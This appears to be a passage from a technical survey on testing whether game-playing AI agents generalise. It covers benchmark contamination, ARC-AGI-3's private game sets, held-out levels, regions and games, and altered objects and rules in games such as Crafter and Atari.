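| Base-model pretraining | Developer of the base model | Unknown, but likely: the game was several years old and players publish many guides |
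| General data added during training | Agent's developers | Unknown: about a fifth of the data in the first two stages was web text and images |
| Gameplay recordings | Agent's developers | Reported absent: players had instructions to stay in Mondstadt |
| Instruction and reasoning data | Agent's developers and annotators | Play is from Mondstadt; written mentions of Liyue not ruled out |
| Reinforcement learning | Agent's developers | None |
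| Prompt and tools | Test designer | Prompt gives the plant's name, colour and location |
| Developers' choices | Agent's developers | Scores that included the unseen tasks guided the choice of two settings |
| Nearest familiar item | Someone who knows the game well | The Cecilia, a white flower that grows on a cliff in Mondstadt |

Each entry should give the date, the model version and how someone checked. The version matters because a later one may have trained on more data. An entry of "absent" is stronger if someone searched the recordings than if someone only reminded the players to avoid the item. If nobody could check, the entry should stay "unknown". The published claim should be no broader than the record, which for this task supports "absent from the gameplay recordings" but not "never seen by the model".

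The last row is there because an agent can succeed on a new object by treating it as an old one. For example, an agent that had often picked Cecilias might collect a Qingxin without any knowledge of Liyue. That would still be a success on an unfamiliar plant, but an easier one than recognising a plant with no counterpart in Mondstadt.

### Release dates, hidden names and probes

The easiest defence against pretraining exposure is to test on a game released after the base model's training cutoff, as Lumine's developers did with Wuthering Waves. The model may still have seen material from the game, because trailers and test versions can be online long before release and the stated cutoff may not cover later stages of training. A game that is too new for this year's model will also probably be in the training data of next year's, so comparing the two models on it would be unfair.

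Hiding names makes it harder for an agent to look up a game or connect it with something from its training. After the audit, Rodionov removed every mention of ARC and the game's identifier from the agent's container, blocked all internet traffic except to the model's provider, and made the game reject a second copy. This took several rounds, and the agent lost web search, which some designers would want it to have. A model might still recognise a game from its pictures. In a commercial game, hiding names would also change the task, since Lumine found unfamiliar characters by reading the names above their heads.

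A designer can also test the base model's knowledge before the agent plays, for example by asking it to name an enemy from a picture, describe the enemy's attacks, or say where a plant grows. The designer should include some invented names to measure how often the model makes up a plausible answer. Correct, specific answers are good evidence that the model has seen the material, but wrong answers are only weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model may recognise something on the screen that it cannot describe when asked. If the test is private, each question sent to a commercial model also reveals part of it to the model's provider.

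The way an agent plays can also suggest that it has seen a game before. For each ARC-AGI-3 level, the foundation estimated the fewest actions needed by someone who already understands the game, and recorded the fewest that any first-time player took. The difference is roughly the number of actions it takes to learn how the game works. If an agent repeatedly goes straight to the solution without exploring, a designer has reason to suspect that it already knew the game.

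### New and private games in ARC-AGI-3

The two strongest defences against prior exposure are to write new games and to keep them private, and ARC-AGI-3 uses both. The foundation behind the benchmark set up its own studio to make the games. Each game has at least six levels on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go", so that players would need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, motion and other agents. Each game's public name is a four-character code, because a descriptive name could give away the goal.

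The studio's games fall into three sets. The 25 public games demonstrate the format. Another 55 are semi-private, and the foundation uses them to test commercial models through the providers' online interfaces, which it says carries a small risk of leakage. The remaining 55 are for the foundation's annual competition and are fully private, so only a few partners have access to them. In ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark, public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one.

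The foundation required every game to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the collection. To compare two of its own games, A and B, it checked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions put together. Writing L for the length of a program, two games are probably too similar if

L(A and B) ≤ ½ × [L(A) + L(B)].

Suppose two games each have a 400-line solution, with 300 lines in common. A single program that solves both would need 500 lines, which is 37.5% less than the 800 lines of the separate solutions, so the games would count as distinct even though their solutions share three quarters of their code.

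The threshold is about as lenient as it could be. A program that solves both games also solves each of them, so it cannot be shorter than the shortest solution to either one. If the separate solutions are as short as possible, the joint program can be at most 50% shorter than the two combined, and only if one program is the shortest solution to both games. Real solutions are somewhat longer than necessary, so the test will catch a few more pairs in practice. It is a useful check for near-duplicates, but a designer who wants each game to have new mechanics would need a stricter threshold.

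New games are expensive. The foundation recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 candidate games. It kept a game only if at least two of about ten first-time players finished it, and the three sets contain 135 games. Participants received $115 to $140 per session, so their fees would total about $56,000 even if each came only once at the lowest rate, not counting the developers' time. The developers often found it harder to think of new games than to program them.

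Because the games are private, outside reviewers cannot check whether the foundation describes them fairly. The foundation also cannot test the strongest commercial models on its most secure set, because their providers do not share the weights. Competition entries run without internet access on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes compressing an open model with 176 billion parameters for one entry so that the model could run on a single graphics card.

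### Why the private games differ from the public ones

The foundation deliberately gave ARC-AGI-3's private games mechanics that overlap little with those of the public games, after its experience with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Those benchmarks use static puzzles in which a model works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Their private tasks were hidden but closely resembled the public ones, which developers were free to train on. OpenAI's o3 system scored 75.7% on semi-private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in 2024 after training on the public training set, according to Chollet (quoted in Willison, 2024).

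The foundation believes that later models trained on much more material of this kind, whether by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2. Models receive the puzzles as grids of numbers, while the version for people shows each number as a colour. The prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code, but in its reasoning the model correctly matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta.

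This is unlikely to be luck, and is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles. But public code and articles about ARC use the same colours, so the incident does not show that any private task had leaked. It also does not show how much the model's score depended on its earlier exposure.

According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reported top scores only on semi-private and private tasks, to reduce the risk of overfitting and contamination. This protects against memorised answers, but much less against a model that has practised on millions of similar puzzles, because the hidden tasks are then only new samples from a familiar range. Making the private games differ from the public ones is meant to make such practice less useful.

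The private games are also much harder, for both people and AI systems, so a lower private score is hard to interpret. Zeng, Wang and colleagues note in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that in July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones. The model may have done better on the public games because it had seen them in training, because their mechanics were more ordinary, or because they were easier. To isolate the effect of exposure, the foundation would need some private games that match the public ones in difficulty and type. A much lower score on those would suggest that exposure was the cause.

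### The argument against public scores

The foundation never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard. Anyone can study the public games, so no one can establish that a system was built without them. To demonstrate the problem, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human moves, much as the Brute replayed button presses on Atari.

It also objects to systems that people have prepared for ARC-AGI-3 in general, by training them on artificial lookalikes or by writing strategies for such puzzles into a harness. Keeping the test games private doesn't prevent this, since such preparation can help with games that nobody outside the foundation has seen. The leaderboard therefore concentrates on general-purpose models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet excludes harnesses that were made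 for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allows general settings that a provider offers to all its customers.

The foundation supports its position with a test of a harness from Duke University that lets a model write Python code to search its record of earlier moves. The Duke team built the harness around three public games, LS20, FT09 and VC33, and with it the model solved all three in about as many actions as people needed. The foundation then tested the harness on the full public set, which the team had not had access to. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game TR87 without the harness and 97.1% with it, but scored 0% on BP35 in both conditions. The foundation concludes that a harness's performance on games its builders have seen does not carry over to unseen ones.

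These two results don't quite support that conclusion, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games that the harness was built around. The 97.1% is itself a success on a game that was new to the builders, so the harness carried over to some new games and not others. Rodionov's harness, which came from a different developer, had the same pattern, scoring 100% on TR87 and less than 5% on BP35 with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. BP35 may be hard for agents of this type, whichever games their builders have studied. A better measure of tuning would compare the gain from the harness on its three development games with the gain on other games of similar difficulty.

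### Studies that use only public games

Researchers outside the foundation often have only the public games to work with, and these are good enough for some questions. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compares four versions of an agent. The simplest keeps written notes on how a game works. The most elaborate writes a program that simulates the game, simplifies it from time to time, and checks it against the record of play. Each comparison uses the same base model for all versions, so they start with the same exposure to the games. With GPT-5.5 at high reasoning effort, the simplest version averaged 58.9% and the most elaborate 65.6%.

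The comparison is sound if earlier exposure helps every version equally. Exposure might help some versions more, because writing a detailed simulation could give a model more chances to recall a game it has seen before. Even so, the difference between two versions' scores is much less sensitive to exposure than either score alone.

In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol, the most elaborate version of Rodionov's agent completed every public level and scored about 99%. Rodionov calls this "public-set saturation only", because the model came out after the public games and nobody had tested the agent on held-out ones. The study hid the games' names, but Rodionov accepts that a model could still recognise a game from what it observes.

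In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) also used the 25 public games. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% in their harness, compared with 58.7% in an ordinary coding harness. They point out that models whose training data ends before the games' release score at most 30% in the benchmark's basic harness. The games were therefore still difficult for models that could not have seen them in pretraining, but this does not show whether the builders fitted their harness to games they could study. Their results on other benchmarks are better evidence on that question. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules, their harness raised GPT-6 Astra's wins from 11 to 19 of 21 public games at medium reasoning effort, so its benefit was not confined to ARC-AGI-3.

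### Fast progress on a private set

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.5% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in May. ARC Prize's *Results*, which appears to list each model's best score under any harness, gives 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July, 99.95% for GPT-6 in September, and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the 2026 competition, which restricts entries to offline systems, scored 72.56%.

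Memorising the public games cannot explain this rise, because the scores come from other games with mostly different mechanics. Part of the rise came from changes in how the models ran. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The games and the model's training were the same in both cases, so exposure cannot explain the difference.

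Leakage of the semi-private games is harder to rule out. Every test of a commercial model sends the games through its provider's computers, and by September the foundation had been running such tests for about six months. There is no public evidence that any provider trained on the games. The competition's games do not pass through a provider, so its scores offer a partial check. Frieder's entry, which used no weights trained on the test games, reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Scores above 70% are therefore possible without leaked games, although this system was built for ARC-AGI-3, so the foundation's objection to special preparation would apply to it.

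Practice on similar games is the main kind of prior exposure that a private test set doesn't rule out. From March, any developer could study the format and generate imitations of the public games, and from May they could also study published replays of models playing those games. If a company did this on a large scale, its model could do well on private games it had never seen because they resembled the ones it had practiced on. The score wouldn't reveal this, even on a private test. Detecting it would require the developer to disclose its training data, or someone to test the model on unfamiliar games in another format.

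DiG-bench provides some evidence of the second kind. Its games use short strings of text instead of coloured grids. It came out in August 2026, less than a month before GPT-6, so its games had little time to enter that model's training. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with only a basic harness and maximum reasoning effort. The model's ability to work out unknown rules therefore extends beyond the ARC-AGI-3 format, though OpenAI may have trained it on other games about discovering rules.

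## Holding out levels, regions and whole games

Once designers know what an agent has already encountered, they decide how far from that experience to test it. Tests range from an unfamiliar spot on a familiar map to a different genre of game. The table lists the usual choices in rough order of distance.

| Held-out content | What changes | What usually stays the same | What a good score supports |
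|---|---|---|---|
| Start states | Position, equipment, nearby threats | Map, graphics, menus, controls, physics | The agent does not depend on one practised route |
| Random seeds | Layout | The generator's objects and rules, graphics, controls | It has not just memorised particular levels |
| Hand-made levels | Layout, and often difficulty | Controls, physics, most objects | It can use familiar rules in a new design |
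| A region | Terrain and scenery, often objects and enemies | Menus, controls, physics, quest markers | Its skills work in another part of the same game |
| A game of the same genre | Graphics, menus, key bindings, some rules | Conventions such as gathering, crafting and fighting | Its skills are not tied to one game |
| A game of another genre | Goals, rules, camera, pace | The screen, and a keyboard or gamepad | It can cope with an unfamiliar kind of game |

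The order is only approximate. A level from a generator with wide settings can differ more from the training levels than a hand-made level that reuses scenery from its neighbour, as the held-out Sonic acts did. Failures also become harder to explain further down the table. When an agent fails from a new start on a familiar map, there are few possible causes. In a new game, it may have misread a menu, pressed the wrong key, missed a rule or failed to recognise a tree.

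### New puzzles and levels under the same rules

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019), an early benchmark of physics puzzles, tests agents separately on new variants of familiar puzzles and on new kinds of puzzle. The puzzles take place in a two-dimensional world of balls and bars. The agent places one ball, or two in a harder version, and the simulation then runs to check whether a goal is met, such as a green ball touching a blue wall. The agent can try each puzzle up to 100 times. Each version has 25 puzzle templates, each with 100 variants that differ in details such as the positions of the pieces. The within-template test uses new variants of templates the agent has trained on, while the cross-template test uses new templates with the same gravity, friction and collisions.

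The score rewards early success. If s(k) is the percentage of puzzles solved within k attempts, then

score = Σ w(k) s(k) / Σ w(k), where w(k) = log(k + 1) − log(k) and k runs from 1 to 100.

The first ten attempts carry about half of the total weight.

| Agent | One ball, within templates | One ball, across templates | Two balls, within templates | Two balls, across templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
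| Random placement | 13.7 | 13.0 | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| DQN | 77.6 | 36.8 | 67.8 | 23.2 |

The random agent's scores hardly change in the one-ball version, so the cross-template puzzles were about as easy to solve by luck as the others. The DQN agent's fall of 41 points therefore probably comes from the unfamiliar templates. Its cross-template score rose to 56.2 when it could keep learning from each test puzzle before starting the next, but that version is no longer zero-shot.

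The choice of held-out templates also made a large difference. Over ten splits of the one-ball puzzles, the DQN agent's cross-template score had a standard deviation of 9.7 points, compared with 1.1 within templates. A single split could have made the agent look much better or worse than it was, so Bakhtin and colleagues report the average of all ten. A designer who holds out one region of a game has the same problem, and can train several agents, each with a different region held out, if training takes little enough compute.

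When a game's levels build on one another, the position of the held-out levels also matters. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, used 20 unpublished games in the style of ARC-AGI-3, with 6 to 12 levels each. The study held out every second level counting back from the last, so an eight-level game would have levels 2, 4, 6 and 8 held out. To make an agent, a language model read a game's source code, without the held-out levels, and wrote the weights of a small neural network, which then played alone. The model could revise the network up to three times after seeing how it did on the levels that were not held out.

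Networks written by GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 61% of attempts on held-out levels that lay between available ones, but only 40% on final levels. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 47% and 31%. Astra's overall score of 56% does not show this difference. Final levels require some extrapolation because there is no later level to show how the game develops, but they may also be harder than the others. Ordinary programs written by the four strongest models succeeded in 97% to 100% of attempts on the held-out levels, so a player who understood the rules could solve the final levels.

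In *Odysseus*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one agent at three distances from its training conditions. They used reinforcement learning to train a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters on the first five levels of Super Mario Land, rewarding it for moving right. They compared the trained model with the same model before reinforcement learning.

| Test | Starting points | Average gain over the untrained model |
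|---|---|---|
| New start states | 50 chosen by hand in the five training levels | 32.2% |
| Held-out levels | 50 chosen by hand in five other levels | 41.5% |
| Another game | The start of all 32 levels of Super Mario Bros. | 23.1% |

These gains are relative, so the higher figure for held-out levels does not mean that the agent played them better than familiar ones. The untrained model may have done worse on the held-out levels, which would make the same absolute improvement a larger relative gain.

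Training helped the agent much less when it started from new points in the levels it had trained on. From the ordinary start of the five training levels, the agent travelled 5.6 times as far as the untrained model, a gain of about 460%. From other points in those levels, the gain was 32%. Some of these hand-picked points may have been unusually hard, close to the end of a level, or beyond where the agent usually got in training. Even so, such a large difference suggests that much of the agent's skill was specific to situations on its usual route. Testing only from the start of each level would not have revealed this.

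The held-out levels were also not entirely new to the model. Before the reinforcement learning, Shi and colleagues trained it on about 5,000 frames from walkthrough videos of all ten levels, including the five later held out. A stronger model supplied descriptions and suggested moves for the frames. This stage did not improve play by itself, but it made the reinforcement learning more effective. Another version, Odysseus-Zero, skipped the stage, so its results on the held-out levels are a cleaner test. Two further levels, which have different controls, were in neither the training nor the test set. Leaving them out made the comparison simpler, but the in-game tests therefore don't measure how the agent would handle new controls.

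### New buildings and new appearances

In research on household robots and navigation, the held-out place is usually a building or a room. In the Room-to-Room benchmark (2018), an agent follows written directions through panoramic photographs of real buildings. ALFRED (2020) sets household chores, such as rinsing a mug, in simulated rooms. Both have a "seen" tier, with new tasks in places used for training, and an "unseen" tier, with tasks in other places. The "unseen" tier keeps the same controls and general kind of task, so it is closely equivalent to a new region in a game, such as Liyue in Lumine's tests.

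Early navigation agents did much worse in unseen buildings, possibly because the directions were worded differently, the routes had a different structure, or the rooms looked different. In *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020) tested these explanations by dividing the environments in new ways and replacing the visual information that the agents received. They found that the agents had become too dependent on low-level visual appearance, as encoded by a standard image-recognition network. Neither the language nor the network of possible routes was responsible. When they gave agents information that was more about the meaning of a scene and less about such visual detail, the agents' results in unseen buildings were competitive with the best earlier ones on Room-to-Room and two related datasets.

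A low score in an unseen building is therefore weak evidence that an agent cannot find its way around a new layout. A designer can separate the effects of layout and appearance by changing one at a time, which is easier in a game than in a photographed building. Lehmann did this with ten renderings of each level, which keep the rules but can turn the board, redraw the objects and swap the colours. Five renderings were available during development, and the other five were held out. The table gives success rates for three versions of the same small network.

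| Network | Practice levels, familiar renderings | Practice levels, new renderings | Held-out levels, all renderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights written by GPT-6 Astra | 80% | 78% | 56% |
| Trained by imitation on the practice levels | 95% | 13% | 11% |
| Reference agent, trained on all levels and renderings | 94% | 94% | 90% |

The network trained by imitation almost always succeeded on its practice levels but usually failed when the same levels looked different. Half of its tests on held-out levels also had an unfamiliar appearance, so its 11% success rate there is poor evidence of how well it handles new layouts. Astra's network, by contrast, did almost as well with new renderings but did worse on new levels.

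The reference agent, which had trained on the held-out levels, shows that a network of this size can play them. Its success also depended on appearance, falling from 90% to 26% on those levels when Lehmann swapped the colours in a way not used in training. The first two rows are not a fully even comparison, because Astra had access to the source code and advance notice that new visual variants were coming, while the network trained by imitation had only examples of play.

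Agents built on large vision-language models may depend less on appearance, since their base models have seen objects in many styles. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team put an agent trained only in games and research simulations into photorealistic streets and landscapes. Genie 3, a model that creates interactive worlds from a description or an image, generated the scenes. The agent could walk to specific points of interest in a wide range of them. This is encouraging, but the team gave demonstrations without measuring a success rate, and finding a visible landmark is easier than following a long set of directions through a building.

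### Recent and well-known games in SIMA 2

SIMA 2, an agent based on Google's Gemini Flash-Lite model, sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. It learned from seven commercial games and three research environments. In its training games, every test starts from a saved state that is absent from the training data, but the maps, menus and items are familiar. The SIMA Team therefore treats these starting points as held-out states and separately tests the agent on held-out games, where the graphics, menus and mechanics are new to it.

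The team chose its two main held-out games, ASKA and Minecraft, for opposite reasons. ASKA, in which the player builds a Viking village, came out in early access in June 2024, so the base model, Gemini, had probably seen little of it. Minecraft is widely discussed, and the team wanted to test whether the agent could use what Gemini already knew about it. Success in Minecraft may show that the agent can put written knowledge into practice, but ASKA is the better test of whether it can cope with an unfamiliar game.

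In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed tasks of 26 of the 50 types, which covered fighting, gathering and crafting. Its predecessor, SIMA 1, completed only two, collecting dirt and fighting a spider. In both games, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. Some of the improvement probably comes from Gemini's general knowledge, which SIMA 1 lacked, but the two agents were also trained differently, so the comparison cannot show how much. Knowledge alone was not enough to play well. Without game training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%.

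To see how hard the new games were, the team recruited people who had played video games before, but never Minecraft or ASKA. The team gave them written instructions on the controls and basic mechanics. Because people learned a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks, the team counted only their first attempts. They succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 Minecraft tasks and 32% on 25 ASKA tasks.

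The 26 out of 50 is a count of task types, each of which had 15 starting configurations. An agent could complete a type in one configuration but fail in most of the others, so comparing this count with the 19% doesn't show that SIMA 2 was far better than a new player. The SIMA Team itself concludes that the agent's initial performance was "approaching" that of a first-time player.

The human figures also depend on the time limits, which were the same for people and the agent. In the training games, even experienced players often ran out of time, and some tasks allowed as little as three seconds. The SIMA Team found that people were more likely to fail because of time, while agents failed because they explored badly. A longer limit might therefore have helped people much more than the agent. The team warns against reading too much into direct comparisons.

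ASKA is also closer to the training games than its release date suggests, because one of them, Valheim, is another Viking survival game in which players gather wood, build shelters and fight. ASKA is therefore a good test of a new game in a familiar genre. For a more distant test, the team used The Gunk, a story-driven game in which the player clears a planet of slime with a suction tool. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes, but a person gave it instructions along the way. It worked out how to use the tool partly from the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen. These labels help in much the same way as the floating names that helped Lumine, so the designer should record which mechanics the game explains.

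### What counts as an unseen game

Two other projects use "unseen games" to mean different things. *Game-TARS* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team, describes an agent trained on more than 500 games and tested on others without further training. In *NitroGen* (2026), Magne, Awadalla and colleagues trained an agent on 40,000 hours of online videos covering more than 1,000 games. For the transfer test, they left one game out of this training, then trained the agent further on recordings of that game.

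| | Game-TARS in web games | NitroGen in a held-out game |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the test game | None | Fine-tuning on a limited set of recordings |
| Information in the prompt | Basic rules and controls | No text |
| Main comparison | New human players and GPT-5 | The same network trained only on the held-out game |
| What success supports | Skills transfer directly to the new game | Earlier training makes it easier to learn the new game |

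NitroGen's headline result is an improvement of up to 52% in success on unseen games. The figure is relative, so an increase from 25% to 38% would count as 52%. It is the best of several results and comes from combat in one 3D action role-playing game, after fine-tuning on 30 hours of recordings. Navigation in the same game improved by 25%, and tasks that depend on the game's own mechanics improved by 5%. In a second game with a less common style, the average improvement across different amounts of data was 10%.

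These results are useful for adapting an agent to a new game with little data, but they do not show that NitroGen can play an unseen game without training on it. The January 2026 abstract is unclear on this point, but in the version that Magne and colleagues published at a conference in June, the sentence about unseen games begins "When fine-tuned".

Magne and colleagues also tested NitroGen without fine-tuning and found no significant difference in performance between tasks with fixed layouts, which the agent might have partly seen in training, and tasks in games that generate a new layout each time. They take this as a sign that the agent can adapt to unseen situations. This evidence is fairly weak because the two groups contain different games, and those with generated layouts may have been easier. Testing fixed and generated levels of the same game would be more informative.

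*Game-TARS* comes closer to a zero-shot test of new games. On four browser games, the agent did better than new human players at a jumping game and a flying game, and was competitive in the other two. The prompt explained the basic rules, which agents have to discover for themselves in ARC-AGI-3, so the test measures whether the agent can apply given rules in a new setting. The games also paused while the agent was thinking.

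The agent's score is its best from at least five runs, and the human score is the best among at least four people. Taking the best result makes an unreliable player look better. An agent that clears a level in 20% of runs has a 67% chance of clearing it at least once in five. The agent trained on more than 500 games, and some of them may closely resemble the test games. One test game is Temple Run, in which a character runs forward automatically and the player dodges obstacles. Many other games copy this format.

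The same paper uses "unseen" more loosely for Minecraft. Its opening figure includes Minecraft among the unseen environments, but *Game-TARS* later states that the agent had trained on a large amount of Minecraft data. Only the tasks and random seeds were new. The agent's 72% success rate on exploration and object tasks is therefore good evidence about new tasks in a known game, and belongs near the top of the ladder of distances.

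Reporting results both before and after fine-tuning would avoid much of this confusion. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) did so for the related problem of inferring a player's key presses and mouse movements from gameplay videos. It tested a model on two games absent from its training and compared it with a specialist model trained for each game. The figures are the percentage of key presses identified correctly.

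| Model | Battlefield 6 | Ogu and the Secret Forest |
|---|---|---|
| General model, no examples | 47.8% | 27.8% |
| General model, short example in its input | 52.6% | 28.0% |
| General model, fine-tuned | 58.6% | 26.9% |
| Specialist model | 62.4% | 11.7% |

Each kind of help improved the result in Battlefield 6, but neither made much difference in Ogu, where the general model was better than the specialist from the start. A single fine-tuned score for each game would not have shown this difference.

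The model got the scale of mouse movements in Battlefield 6 wrong by a factor of more than three without an example, but almost right with a brief one. Mouse sensitivity varies between games and between players, so a large error in scale is weak evidence of whether a model understands a new game. A designer could match the sensitivity to the training games, or give every agent a short calibration period before the test. If the aim is to test adaptation to new controls, the designer should keep the difference in sensitivity and state this in the report.

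### Checking that the held-out place is different

Game developers often reuse parts of a level, rotate them or change their colours, so a held-out level may be almost the same as a training level. One way to find such near-duplicates is to replay a training level's solution on the held-out level. For every held-out start, Lehmann found the training start that looked most similar on the 64-by-64 grid and replayed its solution. This worked 2.5% of the time on average and at most 26% of the time in any one game. Few of the held-out levels could therefore have been near-copies in this sense.

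Lehmann also looked for levels that an agent could solve without looking at the screen, by repeating one action or alternating between two. The best such pattern for each game succeeded 3.9% of the time on average, but 46% of the time in one game. Lehmann would have excluded any game in which either method reached 50%. A reviewer might prefer a stricter limit, and should in any case ask for each game's success rate, since the average doesn't reveal the 46%.

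Replaying button presses is less useful in a three-dimensional or partly random game. A small difference in position can make the old solution fail even if the two places are otherwise identical. In such games, the designer can instead compare the maps directly, allowing for rotation and mirroring, and watch an agent's route through any places that match.

Shared assets, such as textures, models and icons, need a separate check. A region can have a new layout but use the same trees, doors and chests as the training region. This helps when testing navigation, because the agent will not fail because of an unfamiliar door, but a good score then gives no evidence that the agent can recognise new things. If the designer has the game's files, a list of the assets used in each region shows how many the regions share. Otherwise, someone who knows the game can compare screenshots from the test tasks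 with the training data.

Differences in mechanics are the hardest to see in a screenshot. NitroGen's earlier training helped greatly with combat in a new game but hardly at all with tasks specific to that game, so how well the agent seemed to transfer would depend heavily on the share of fights in the benchmark. Before choosing tasks, a designer can list the rules and actions each candidate requires and mark those that never occur in training. If every rule and action occurs in training, the test can still support a claim about new layouts or scenery, but not one about new mechanics.

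The tasks must also last long enough for a new mechanic to matter. Suppose the training region is a forest and the held-out region is a snowfield where the cold slowly drains the player's health. An agent has to find warmth to survive there for ten minutes, but it can pick up a nearby plant in ten seconds, before the cold has much effect. A benchmark of such short tasks would test the agent on snowy scenery but not on the new mechanic.

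## Holding out objects and changing the rules

An object can be new to an agent in its appearance, its effect in the game, or both. Suppose the traveller in the hills has trained in levels where red berries restore health and nuts fall from shaken trees. A designer could add at least four kinds of "novel object" to the test levels.

| Kind of novelty | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| New look, old function | Blue berries that restore health | Recognising a familiar thing in a new form |
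| Old look, new function | Red berries that drain health | Noticing that a habit no longer works, and dropping it |
| New combination of known properties | Red berries that fall when the traveller shakes a tree | Putting together two things learned separately |
| New mechanic | A seed that grows into a bridge beside a river | Working out a rule with no counterpart in training |

An agent could eat the blue berries or shake the berry tree on its first attempt, because what it learned in training still applies. But it can't know that red berries now drain health, or that a seed will become a bridge, until it tries them or finds a clue. For those two objects, the designer should allow several encounters and measure how quickly the agent's behaviour changes.

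The designer can build any of these tests by copying a level that the agent reliably completes and changing one property of one object. If the object's position, the instruction and the rest of the level stay the same, that change is the likely cause of a lower score. The bridge seed has both a new look and a new rule, so it needs a second level in which a seed with the same picture just restores health. This would show whether the unfamiliar picture alone lowers the score. The designer can combine changes after measuring each one separately.

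### New colours and quantities in Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, with 22 achievements such as collecting wood and defeating a zombie. In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents in the Open World Survival Game*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) gave the most common objects, including trees, cows and zombies, four versions that differ mainly in colour. The agents trained mostly on the first version, and the test levels contained only the other three. The table shows how the results changed as those three became rarer in training. The second agent divides the screen into patches and learns which ones to attend to.

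| Share of each test version in training | Standard agent: train / test | Patch-based agent: train / test |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9.2 / 9.2 | 9.7 / 9.7 |
| 16% | 9.9 / 10.0 | 9.6 / 10.6 |
| 4% | 10.1 / 9.1 | 10.5 / 9.4 |
| 1% | 10.5 / 7.3 | 10.3 / 9.3 |
| 0% | 10.5 / 7.3 | 11.1 / 8.0 |

Both agents did well when each test version made up 16% of the training objects, and worse when they had never seen the test versions. Even a 1% share seems to have helped the patch-based agent, though its scores varied by about a point between training runs. A designer who calls an object "unseen" should therefore check that it is completely absent from training.

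The agents could score 7 or 8 on the test without recognising most of the recoloured objects. Some things, such as water, kept their usual appearance, and Stanić and colleagues think the agents relied on these and on luck. The scoring formula also gives great weight to rare successes. Raising an achievement's success rate from 0% to 1% adds about as much to the score as raising it from 50% to 100%. Separate success rates for the achievements that require a recoloured object would be more informative.

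A second set of variants changes the number of objects. A standard agent trained in an easy version, with four times the usual resources and far fewer enemies, scored 13.1 there but only 8.8 in the ordinary game. Most of this fall came from the ordinary game being harder, since a standard agent trained in the ordinary game scored only 10.3. The patch-based agent's score fell further, from 18.6 to 12.8, but this is not evidence of poor generalisation, because it still beat a patch-based agent trained in the ordinary game, which scored 11.1.

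The most extreme test moved agents from the easy version to a hard version with about one-fifteenth as many trees and 20 times as many zombies. The patch-based agent's score fell from 17.8 to 4.9. Without a score for an agent trained in the hard version, we can't tell how much of this drop came from unfamiliarity.

### Easier games that agents play worse

If an agent scores lower after a change that makes the game easier, difficulty cannot explain the drop. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a collection of altered Atari games that can be used for such tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 200 variations, made by overwriting values in the game's memory during play.

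In ordinary Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the paddle. One variation freezes the opponent's paddle while the ball moves towards the agent. This should make the game easier, but agents that rely on the opponent's position do worse. A map of which parts of the screen influence the agent would not reveal the problem, because it highlights the ball and both paddles. In Freeway, a variation stops all the cars, so the chicken can walk straight across.

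To check that the variations were easier than the originals, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people to test 15 games and one variation of each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. People scored higher on the variation in 13 games, slightly lower in one and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. The trained agents did much worse on most of the variations. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

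These figures probably overstate how often a simple change breaks an agent, because Blüml and colleagues chose variations that most agents had already done badly on. The human comparison is slightly uneven, since people played the variation last, after more practice, and could learn during the 15 minutes, while the agents' policies were fixed. But extra practice is unlikely to explain why people improved while agents lost half their score. On a wider set of about 30 variations, every agent's score fell, though IMPALA's average stayed above that of expert human players. Both its relative loss and its remaining skill are worth reporting.

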